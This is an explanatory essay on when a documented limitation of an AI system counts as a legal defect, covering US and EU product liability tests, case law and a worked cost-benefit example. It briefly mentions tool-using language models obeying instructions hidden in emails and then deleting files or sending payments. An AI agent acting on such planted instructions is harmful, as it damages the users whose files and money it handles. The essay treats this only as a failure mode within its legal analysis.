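# When a documented limitation of an AI system counts as a defect

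## What is the difference between a limitation and a defect?

A capability gap is a task or condition in which an AI system performs worse than its use requires. Developers find many such gaps in testing before sale and often document them in an owner's manual, the terms of use, or a model card or system card (documents that AI companies publish with a model to describe its training, test results and weak points). A gap that the maker has described in this way is a documented limitation. A defect, in law, is a finding that the product was unsafe in a way that makes the maker liable. A maker can describe a gap accurately and still owe damages for it, but many gaps, documented or not, never amount to a defect.

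The question comes up in cars, content moderation and software agents. Partial driving automation (Level 2 on SAE International's scale) steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. The carmaker may state in the manual that the system can fail to react to a stopped vehicle ahead. A content filter blocks or flags text or images judged harmful, and its developer may report that it misses more threats in languages that were rare in the training data. A language model with tool use can call software functions that act on files, accounts or other systems. Its system card may give the rate at which the model obeyed an instruction that testers had hidden in an email (prompt injection).

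### Kinds of defect and kinds of liability

US law recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the standard example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass, while the rest of the batch is sound. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that users could not see for themselves.

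An injured person can sue a product's maker for negligence or under strict liability. For negligence, the claimant has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was, so the claimant does not have to find a lapse on the assembly line. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces this rule to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who proposed it in a separate opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) and later wrote the majority opinion adopting it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). His reasons were largely practical: manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and they can insure against the injuries and treat the premium as a cost of doing business.

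That reasoning fits the exploding bottle better than a complaint about a design. Sharkey recounts that most product cases in the 1960s concerned manufacturing defects, and that when claimants later turned to designs and warnings, courts became more willing to consider how sensibly the maker had acted. Most courts now judge a design by some version of the risk-utility test, which weighs its dangers against its benefits and the available alternatives. Some ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, either instead of that test or in addition to it. For warnings, courts ask what was reasonable. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, likewise say that design claims fall under either strict liability or an inquiry that resembles negligence.

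Strict liability therefore offers less to someone who objects to how an AI system works than to someone injured by a cracked bottle. For a documented limitation, it still matters whether the claim is based on negligence or strict liability. In a negligence case, a sentence in a system card is evidence that the maker knew of the danger, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Under pure strict liability, the maker's knowledge is irrelevant.

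### Who draws the line

A court, a regulator and an engineer may each have to decide whether the same gap is acceptable. They decide for different purposes, so their answers can differ without anyone having made a mistake.

A court acts after a person or group has been harmed, and decides who bears the loss. Sharkey stresses that the prospect of paying also has an indirect effect, leading makers to test and add precautions before launch. A vehicle regulator deciding on a recall considers the whole fleet. It needs no claimant, and the remedy is to repair cars that people are still driving, including those that have never crashed. An engineer decides before release, when there may be no victim and no broken part, whether the residual risk is low enough to ship. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures and that someone has decided to accept. Safety engineers have their own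 terms for hazards that arise even though every component works.

None of these decisions settles the others. A jury need not agree with the committee that approved a release, and a verdict for one driver does not get other drivers' cars repaired. Official approval before sale also does not guarantee that every risk has been found. Sharkey gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews clinical trials before it allows a drug to be sold. New risks almost always emerge once a much larger and more varied population takes the drug. She expects lawsuits over AI to reveal similar information, at least until regulators have their own rules.

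### Why machine learning blurs the line

A cracked bottle clearly has a defect rather than a limitation, because it differs from other bottles of its kind and from the design drawing. Machine learning systems have few such reference points.

Whether a known error rate counts as a defect depends on whether it was good enough for the system's particular use. Developers measure error rates before sale, and the rates are never zero. If a content filter misses 1 percent of harmful posts and users upload 10 million harmful posts a month, the filter will let about 100,000 through. The developer could have calculated that total before launch, but nobody could have predicted which posts the filter would miss. Engineers can make the filter stricter so that it misses fewer harmful posts (false negatives), but it will then block more harmless ones (false positives). A single miss cannot be enough to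 prove a defect, because every filter would then be defective on the day it went on sale. Publishing the error rate cannot be a complete excuse either, because a developer could then escape liability for a very bad filter by disclosing its error rate.

The blueprint is also hard to identify. Every customer gets the same trained model, which is a large set of numbers fixed by training. If those numbers are the blueprint, a faithful copy always matches it, and only something like a corrupted file or a faulty camera could be a manufacturing defect. If the blueprint is instead what the maker intended ("brake for stopped vehicles"), every error departs from it, and the maker would be strictly liable for all of them. The first reading is closer to the bottle case, where the drawing was separate from what anyone hoped the product would do. On that reading, someone who objects to a model's ordinary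 behavior is objecting to its design.

A fuller specification would help, but nobody can write a complete one. An engineer can specify a stopping distance in meters, but there is no such measure for "block harassment" or "book me a sensible trip." Gabison and Xian point out that a person who delegates a task to a language-model agent cannot anticipate every scenario, because doing so would take prohibitive effort, and that gaps in the instructions can lead to harmful side effects. They also note that the same model may behave differently each time it gets the same request, so a passed test is weaker evidence than it would be for a machine part.

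NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has used this point against an Illinois bill that would make AI providers strictly liable. It argues that outcomes depend on what users type and how they interpret the answer, and that no developer can predict every way a system might fail. This argument is somewhat persuasive for failures that nobody foresaw, but much less so for a documented limitation, because the maker did predict that failure.

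Updates add a further difficulty, since the product that injures someone in March may not be the one that the maker tested in January. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* raises the concern that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data, which leaves no fixed design to judge. Sharkey thinks the law can cope, because manufacturers already have duties after sale. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a company that sold turbines without asbestos could still be responsible for failing to warn about asbestos gaskets that others fitted later. *DeVries* was a maritime case, and state courts need not follow it, but the principle suits software fairly well because a software company, unlike a bottler, can change its product after selling it. Such changes can happen overnight and make the product's documentation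 out of date just as quickly.

### Four objections to one gap

People who say that an AI system "should not have done that" may have any of four complaints in mind.

A complaint about a limitation can take four forms. The first is that the system should have been able to handle the situation. Fixing this takes a better model, better sensors or more training data, and sometimes no such fix exists yet. The second is that the maker knew about the gap and let the system operate in places or on tasks where it mattered, when the maker could have restricted its use. The third is that the system gave no sign of trouble when it reached the edge of its competence, or when the person supervising it had stopped paying attention. These three complaints are about design. The fourth is about warnings, which include what the maker told users in both the manual and the advertising.

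In the three product areas they look like this:

| Complaint | Partial driving automation | Content filter | Language model with tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap itself | The car does not brake for a stopped truck | The filter misses threats in a less common language | The model obeys an instruction planted in an email |
| Where the system runs | The driver can switch it on where traffic crosses the road | A platform relies on the filter alone in a country where people speak that language | The model can send payments without anyone's approval |
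| Detection at run time | No alarm sounds when the driver looks away | Uncertain cases never reach a human moderator | The model does not pause when an action has nothing to do with the user's request |
| What the maker told users | Advertisements suggest that the car drives itself | The published accuracy figure covers English only | The system card gives the failure rate, but the sign-up page does not |

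Keeping the complaints separate matters because a good answer to one may not answer another. A carmaker may be right that no company can yet build a camera system that recognizes every stopped truck. That answers the complaint about the gap itself, but not the complaint that the carmaker let drivers use the system on roads where stopped trucks are common. The sentence in the manual strengthens this latter complaint because it shows that the company knew about the gap. However, restricting the system to fewer roads makes it less useful, and people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

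### Is software a product at all?

A US court must find that something is a product before applying strict product liability to it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but nonbinding summary of US law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. SCOCAblog explains that the definition can also cover intangible things if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. It excludes services, and a person harmed by a service must normally prove negligence. Software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Sharkey would drop the distinction and treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can cause.

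US courts disagree about whether software is a product, and most of the rulings so far concern social media. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl decided that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. One of those claims, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, went to a jury, which found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, so claimants can lose the product argument and still win the case. The federal court handling parallel lawsuits declined to call whole platforms products but accepted that particular design features could be. Claimants have adapted their complaints to these rulings. Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026) reports that Caitlin Burke of Stanford analyzed seventy complaints from the federal litigation and found that they recast harms from algorithms, notifications and image filters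 in the language of product liability.

The leading chatbot ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, takes the same approach. The case concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The complaint alleged, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. It is therefore easier to bring a claim over where and how a chatbot operates than over its words. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling's reasoning.

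The next test of whether a chatbot is a product may come in California. In the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen M. Murphy combined a group of lawsuits against OpenAI into one proceeding. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there, and The National Law Review lists the question as unsettled. State legislators could settle it first. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), would deem chatbots products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care.

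The European Union has answered this question with Directive 2024/2853, which extends liability without fault to AI and other software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to Inside Privacy. Not all will meet the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found five days before it that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Under the directive, a failure to supply security updates can itself be a defect. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith, so terms of use that shift all risk to the customer will not protect them.

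Under the product rules, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money that the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with claims outside those rules, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to revive AI liability rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

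## What safety is a user entitled to expect?

Under strict liability, the maker's care does not matter, so a court needs another measure of how safe the product should have been. One measure is what ordinary users expect. US courts adopted it in the 1960s, and many have since replaced or narrowed it. The European Union has used its own version since 1985 and will extend it to software on December 9, 2026.

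### The American test

The test goes back to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute endorsed in 1965. Under the rule, reprinted in LSU Law's *Products Liability*, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm the product causes. The vast majority of states have adopted the section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

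Two official comments explain the phrase. Under comment g, a product is in a defective condition if, when it leaves the seller, it is in a state that the eventual consumer does not contemplate and that will be unreasonably dangerous to that consumer. Comment i requires the product to be more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would contemplate, given "the ordinary knowledge common to the community". The drafters wanted to make clear that sugar, butter and liquor are not defective merely because they carry well-known health risks. Comment i therefore protects the maker of a product with a limitation, provided the limitation is common knowledge.

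The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) concerned a less obvious limitation. Ray Barker, a substitute operator with little training, was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on ground that sloped in several directions. When the load seemed to tip, his coworkers shouted to him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber struck him as he scrambled away. Defense experts testified that the loader was stable on the terrain it was built for and that Barker had taken it onto a slope it was unsuited for. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find a design defect only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use," and they sided with the defendants ten to two.

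The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. It held that the jury should have considered reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, and that the public's low opinion of a dangerous product does not reduce the maker's responsibility. In an earlier case, the court had held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole. *Barker* therefore gave claimants two routes. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In California, a product that meets consumer expectations can still be defective under the second route.

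In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California then narrowed the first route. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with a skidding car, a front wheel broke loose, and she fractured both ankles. She blamed the design of the frame and the wheel bracket, while General Motors blamed the force of the crash. The court held that ordinary drivers have no idea how such parts should behave in a complicated collision, so the judge should not have given the jury the consumer-expectation instruction. It let her $1.65 million award stand because the trial had depended on engineering evidence anyway.

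Since *Soule*, California claimants can use the consumer expectations test only when users' everyday experience supports the conclusion that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions. The court's examples were a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, one whose brakes fail as it leaves the dealership, and one that rolls over and catches fire in a two-mile-per-hour collision. The test is powerful where it applies because the maker cannot defend the design with expert evidence about its costs and benefits.

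States use different tests for design defects. Kansas and Oregon still judge designs mainly by consumer expectations. Pennsylvania, like California, lets claimants choose between that test and risk-utility balancing. Texas requires proof of a safer alternative design, as does Iowa, which follows the Restatement (Third). Florida's highest court declined to follow the Restatement (Third) in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer expectations test. Florida law governed *Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known trial over partial driving automation.

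### How a documented limitation enters the test

Suppose a carmaker writes in the manual that its Level 2 system may not brake for a stopped vehicle at highway speed. The test under comment i is whether ordinary buyers know this, and a sentence in a manual does not make it common knowledge. Far fewer people know that a car can follow moving traffic smoothly and still drive into a parked fire truck than know that whiskey makes people drunk.

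Some limitations become common knowledge, usually because people run into them. Most regular chatbot users have seen a chatbot invent a fact, and a court could reasonably find that an ordinary user expects this to happen sometimes. Such a finding could end the claim in a state that relies on comment i alone, but in California it would rule out only the first route, the consumer-expectations test.

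Documentation can also raise expectations. A developer that publishes a 99 percent detection rate for its content filter gives customers a reason to rely on it. If the figure covers only English, a customer who moderates posts in Tagalog may reasonably expect far more than the filter can do.

The case is harder when the manual states the gap but everything else about the product suggests otherwise. *Barker* links the test to warranty law, under which putting a product on the market implies that it will safely do the job it was built for. Buyers learn what that job is mostly from the name and the advertising. A carmaker may choose a name that suggests a chauffeur and run advertisements that show a driver with his hands in his lap. Everyday use then reinforces the message, as the car safely stops behind other vehicles at hundreds of red lights. The court in *Soule* observed that consumers govern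 their own conduct by their expectations. A driver who has gradually stopped watching the road is doing that, so one sentence in the manual is weak evidence of what he expected.

Section 402B of the same Restatement allows a separate claim for misleading advertising. A seller who misrepresents an important fact about a product to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the misrepresentation, even if the seller was honest and careful. The manual matters more for this claim, because a driver who has read a page contradicting an advertisement will find it harder to show justified reliance on the advertisement. A suggestive product name may also be too vague to count as a statement of fact.

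A claimant must still persuade the judge that the expectation test applies, which can be hard with an unusual product, as the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows. Four days after buying a Tesla Model X, Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in the car with the doors open. The car had no start button. Her two-and-a-half-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and drove into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. Tesla offered an optional setting that required a PIN before the car could be driven. Harcourt had not read the manual and did not know about the PIN, but testified that she would have used it.

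Harcourt relied only on the expectation test, and she lost. The California Court of Appeal identified two main situations in which the state's highest court had allowed the test. One is the absence or failure of a common safety device in a common situation, such as a bus seat with no grab bar within reach. The other is an extreme malfunction. The court found that a toddler starting a car fit neither. It accepted that consumers may well expect two-year-olds to be unable to drive off, but said an unexpected injury is not enough, because almost every injury is unexpected. It added that assumptions about ordinary cars might not apply to the Model X, which Harcourt had called "not a normal car." The trial judge had said that the car might be defective, but that Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit route.

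This reasoning is a problem for people injured by new AI products, because the more unusual a product is, the harder it is to show that its users share any expectations of it. A driver whose car hits a stopped truck in clear daylight could compare the crash to a brake failure. The carmaker would reply that the result, like the injuries in *Soule*, depended on the details of the crash, such as the speed, the angle and what the cameras detected. The driver's argument seems stronger if the failure occurs in traffic the driving system handles every day, and much weaker if the truck is lying overturned across the road at night.

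### People who read nothing

A pedestrian has not read the manual, seen the dashboard warnings or agreed to any terms. Section 402A covers users and consumers, and its caveat leaves open whether it also covers harm to anyone else. California's highest court extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). It reasoned that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers because buyers, unlike bystanders, can inspect the product and choose a reputable maker.

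Comment i refers to the buyer's expectations. But if a warning to the driver lowered the standard, it would also reduce the protection of a pedestrian who never received the warning and gained nothing from the car. It makes more sense to use the expectations of people in the pedestrian's position, who expect an approaching car to brake for them whether a person or a computer controls it. Courts that find this too speculative can use the risk-utility test, which can count harm to bystanders directly.

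The same difficulty arises with language models that use tools. A company may know from the system card that its agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in emails, but the people whose files the agent deletes after following such instructions have probably never heard of the system card.

### The European version

The European test avoids part of this problem because it uses the public's expectations rather than the buyer's. Since 1985, EU law has treated a product as defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. The word "entitled" makes this a legal judgment, so a court does not need to find out what people actually expected.

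*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English High Court case, is one of the strictest applications of that standard. The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The health authorities argued that the public was not entitled to expect a level of safety that was impossible to achieve.

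Mr Justice Burton rejected the argument. He held that the public were entitled to expect clean blood, because nobody had told them about the risk and they had not accepted it. The doctors' knowledge did not count as the public's knowledge, and it was irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the infection. The authorities also relied on the development risk defense, which protects a producer if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. He held that this defense does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can tell which bag is infected.

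An AI developer is in a similar position if it knows a model's failure rate but cannot predict the next failure. A system card read mainly by engineers is like the doctors' knowledge of the risk. But an infected bag differed from the other bags, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Burton called the infected bags non-standard products, and for standard products he accepted that a court should compare the product with others on the market. A carmaker could therefore point out that rival systems miss stopped trucks just as often.

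Later English judges have been less strict. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip implant that broke, Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that courts may consider whether the maker could have avoided the risk, and at what cost. He also found the distinction between standard and non-standard products unhelpful. The High Court took a similar approach in *Gee v DePuy* (2018). These rulings bring the English test closer to risk-utility balancing, although Burton's judgment remains the clearest statement of the opposite view.

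In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the individual product has the fault. The manufacturer had found that a sealing component in its pacemakers might deteriorate and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some of its implantable defibrillators might stick. It told doctors about both problems. German health insurers sued to recover the cost of replacing devices, although nobody had shown that those particular devices were faulty. The court stressed that the patients were particularly vulnerable and could therefore expect a high level of safety.

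In that case the manufacturer's own disclosure helped the claimants because it identified the group of suspect devices. A notice that a driving system has an abnormally high failure rate could likewise identify every car that runs the same software as suspect. The ruling would not extend to every documented weakness, because all products have some failure rate and the ruling concerned pacemakers, which users depend on to stay alive.

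### What Article 7 adds

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the basic standard and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including several listed in the article that bear directly on AI.

Courts consider a product's presentation, labeling, design, technical features and instructions, so a documented limitation is one of the circumstances they weigh in deciding whether the product is defective. Documentation carries limited weight, however. In the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the European Union says that a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects" of a product, because the standard is the safety the public is entitled to expect, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

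**Foreseeable use** includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A carmaker that tells drivers to watch the road at all times will therefore have to explain how its design deals with drivers who predictably stop watching.

Courts consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for any harm that behavior causes. A developer cannot defend against a claim by saying that the system learned the behavior from its users.

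Courts normally judge a product's safety as of when the maker placed it on the market, but if the maker keeps control afterwards, they judge it as of when that control ends. Under the directive, the ability to supply software updates counts as control, so most makers of cars, filters and language models will keep it for years. Under Article 11, a maker cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after launch if its own update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect.

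**Better products.** Under Article 7(3), the release of a better product, update or upgrade does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Without this rule, every improved model would be evidence against its predecessor, giving developers a reason to delay improvements. A claimant can still use the update as one piece of evidence. The rule offers little protection to a company that has a fix for a dangerous gap and withholds it from existing users.

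Courts must also consider foreseeable interactions with other products, safety-relevant cybersecurity rules, recalls and the needs of the intended users. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, they must consider any failure to do so. This may help people who sue over safety features, but only for the harms that the directive covers, which include physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes the only copies of a family's photographs, the family may have a claim for the cost of restoring them.

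Article 10 makes some of this easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by the court. The maker can rebut either presumption. A sudden swerve would probably qualify as an obvious malfunction, but a missed post would be harder to classify.

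The development risk defense remains in Article 11, but it offers little protection for a documented limitation. A developer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered a limitation it described in its own system card.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, which would have left out products launched on that day, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products, so a car sold in November 2026 stays under the old law even if it crashes in 2028. It is less clear which directive covers an AI service that launched in 2025 and changes every month. The new directive restarts the ten-year limit on claims when a substantially modified product becomes available, but Article 2 has no similar rule for deciding which directive applies.

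Many member states were late in writing the directive into national law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended only on November 12, as Januschewsky reports. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in the late states will depend on existing national law until their parliaments act.

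### Should US courts revive the test for AI?

Some US tort scholars favor bringing back the expectation test for AI malfunctions. They start from the Restatement (Third), under which a malfunction is a departure from what the maker intended. That definition works for an airbag, because its engineers specify the physical signals that should trigger it. If the bag responds to those signals correctly, it has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt.

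AI developers often state their safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content," so this definition again makes them strictly liable for every error. A company that adds a safety filter would be liable for everything the filter misses, but could avoid that liability by having no filter. This would discourage developers from adding safeguards.

Under the revived test, a failure counts as a malfunction only if the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People given an adequate warning do not expect a filter to catch everything, so one missed post would not prove a defect. But a filter that let through nearly all threats of violence would still fall short of what people expect.

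Supporters point to the history of section 402A, which they trace to a form of warranty that a seller could not disclaim by contract. Pushaw recounts Professor Priest's narrower argument that the founders of section 402A meant only to make it easier to recover for manufacturing defects. This dispute matters less than whether the test would work for AI, since state courts can adopt a good rule whatever its drafters intended.

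The main objection is that nobody has settled expectations of a new technology. General Motors made a broader version of it in *Soule*, calling the test an "unworkable, amorphic, fleeting standard" that depends on the opinions of people who know little about how safe a complex product can be. It also complained that a jury looks at one accident instead of asking whether the design serves all users in all situations. This second point applies well to AI. Jurors who see one crash into a stopped truck may not consider the drivers who would be hit from behind if the car braked more readily for harmless objects.

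In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Nguyen (2026) argues that Australian product liability law, which is largely based on the European directive, is hard to apply to AI systems because they are autonomous, complex and reliant on constant updates. He considers rebuilding the test of defectiveness for AI the most important reform.

One reply is that people can have minimum expectations of a machine they do not understand. In *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), a loading-dock plate flew apart hours after a forklift had struck it. A California appeal court allowed the expectation test, although few jurors would know anything about such plates. The court wrote that some accidents are so bizarre that a juror might think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." Someone who asks an AI agent to summarize an inbox does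 not need to understand language models to expect that the agent will not send money to a stranger.

Expectations also settle with time. By 1995 a California court considered airbags common enough for ordinary consumers to form expectations about them, and in 2002 another court applied the test to an airbag that had failed to open in a serious collision. But the California Court of Appeal notes in *Harcourt* that a different court refused to apply the test to an airbag in a low-speed crash. People may therefore share expectations about some uses of a technology long before they share them about others.

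These replies are convincing for gross failures but do not help with error rates. Nobody knows from everyday life whether a filter should miss 1 percent of threats or 3 percent, or how often a driving system may brake for a shadow. A European judge can decide what the public is entitled to expect, but will need some reason to choose one figure over another. The obvious approach is to consider what a better design could have achieved and at what cost, a comparison the High Court allowed in *Wilkes*.

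The revived test also gives the developer some control over the standard. If adequate warnings lower what consumers expect, a company can reduce its liability by thoroughly describing its product's failures, including those it could have fixed cheaply. The test would then need a second way to prove a defect, like the one in *Barker*, so that a well-publicized danger could still count as a defect when the maker had no good reason to leave it in the design.

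## Was there a safer design worth its cost?

Most US courts already have a test for designs, the risk-utility test, that does not depend on what users expected. Under this test, a design is defective if the maker passed over a safer one that would have prevented harm greater than its added cost. A gap that surprised every user may therefore not be a defect if closing it would have cost too much or caused worse accidents elsewhere.

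### Wade's factors and the Hand formula

Courts took the test largely from John Wade, a torts scholar at Vanderbilt University. In *On the Nature of Strict Tort Liability for Products* (1973), he listed seven factors for judging a product:

1. how useful it is to the user and to the public
2. how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive
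5. whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
6. whether users would know about the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings
7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance

Many courts adopted this list or a close copy. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) gives New York's version, which comes from *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983). A Canadian judge weighed similar factors in *Rentway v. Laidlaw*, according to the legal research company Alexi.

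Documenting a limitation directly affects only one of Wade's factors, the user's awareness of the danger. It also has some effect on the user's ability to avoid harm, since a driver who knows that the car will not brake for a stopped truck can brake himself. Neither effect matters much when the injured person is a pedestrian who never saw the manual.

Wade didn't weight his seven factors, so two juries could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether the product is defective. He suggested that the court assume the seller knew about the danger, then ask whether a reasonable seller would still have sold the product. When the maker has documented the limitation, the court doesn't need to assume that knowledge, so a strict liability claim about the design is very close to a negligence claim.

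The Hand formula offers a rough way to do the weighing. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and sank with its cargo. He named three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

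B < P × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barge has a 1 percent chance of breaking loose in a year and causing a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. An attendant who costs $3,000 a year and always prevents the accident is worth paying for. But if he only halves the chance of an accident, he saves $2,500 a year, and the owner can reasonably do without him. In practice, P × L has to mean the expected harm the precaution would remove, and B has to include everything the precaution would make worse.

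### The reasonable alternative design

The American Law Institute included this comparison in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), adopted in 1997. Under that section, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks by adopting a "reasonable alternative design," and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe."

A claimant starts by identifying a risk that the maker could have foreseen, which is easy if the maker documented it. The claimant then describes a specific alternative design that was available when the maker sold the product, and shows that it would have prevented or reduced the injury. Finally, the court compares the extra safety with the extra cost. Under the official comments, this comparison includes production costs, maintenance, appearance and the range of choice left to consumers. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes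 Revisions* notes that it also includes the size of the foreseeable risks, and that consumer expectations remain a factor but no longer form a separate standard.

A product's benefits count in the comparison only to the extent that the safer design would sacrifice some of them. If courts weighed a car's total benefit to society against the harm from a badly placed fuel tank, no fuel tank would ever be defective, because the benefit is far greater. In *Toward a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness* (1997), David Owen called the narrower comparison "micro-balancing" and urged courts to keep to it. A developer can't answer a claim about one missing safeguard by pointing to all the crashes its driving system prevents, because the system might prevent those crashes with the safeguard too.

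Section 2(b) has been controversial since its drafting. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the rule as the Restatement's official Reporters, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They trace it to earlier US case law and maintain that most courts already followed it. *Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)*, a judge's assessment, calls the rule pragmatic and workable but has doubts about egregiously unsafe products, because a product can be so dangerous and so useless that no safer version of it exists. The Restatement's comments make an exception for such "manifestly unreasonable" designs, such as an exploding novelty cigar.

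Critics see the rule as unduly favoring manufacturers. Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2014) quotes two of them. Frank Vandall wrote in 1994 that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law," and in 2000 Patrick Lavelle accused the Reporters of being aligned with special interest groups. Clune (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, makes the more practical objection that a judge can end a case before trial if the claimant has no adequate alternative design, so no jury weighs the factors.

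Clune's objection is the most serious one for AI. A claimant with a dangerous ladder can hire an engineer to design a better one, but most of the evidence about a better model is on the developer's servers. California avoids much of this problem because *Barker* requires the maker to justify the design. That seems fairer when only the maker can compare the designs.

### A worked example

A carmaker sells a cruise system that follows moving traffic but ignores stationary objects at high speed. Its sensors constantly pick up signs, bridges and parked cars beside the road, and if the system reacted to all of them, the car would often brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Ford made a comparable choice for speeds above 62 mph. The example's own numbers are all invented.

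With the original design, the fleet has 12 severe crashes a year into stopped vehicles, costing $5 million each, and 20 false-braking crashes, costing $50,000 each. The claimant proposes a more sensitive design that does respond to stationary objects. It would cut the severe crashes to 4 but raise the false-braking crashes to 400, and the engineering would cost $8 million a year.

| Yearly cost (invented) | Original design | Sensitive design |
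|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes at $5 million | 12 crashes, $60 million | 4 crashes, $20 million |
| False-braking crashes at $50,000 | 20 crashes, $1 million | 400 crashes, $20 million |
| Extra engineering | none | $8 million |
| Total | $61 million | $48 million |

Under the Hand formula, the sensitive design avoids $40 million of severe harm. Its burden is $27 million, with $8 million for engineering and $19 million for the additional false-braking crashes. Because the burden is smaller than the harm avoided, the original design is defective. The sensitive design's higher crash total, 404 against 32, doesn't change this result because nearly all of its crashes are minor.

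Which design is better depends heavily on the estimates. At 660 false-braking crashes a year, the sensitive design costs $61 million, the same as the original, and above that number the original is better. The original is also better if an average false-braking crash costs more than about $84,000, which is quite possible on a fast road, or if a severe crash costs less than about $3.4 million. Both sides would hire experts to argue about these figures, and an honest expert might estimate anywhere from 300 to 900 false-braking crashes a year.

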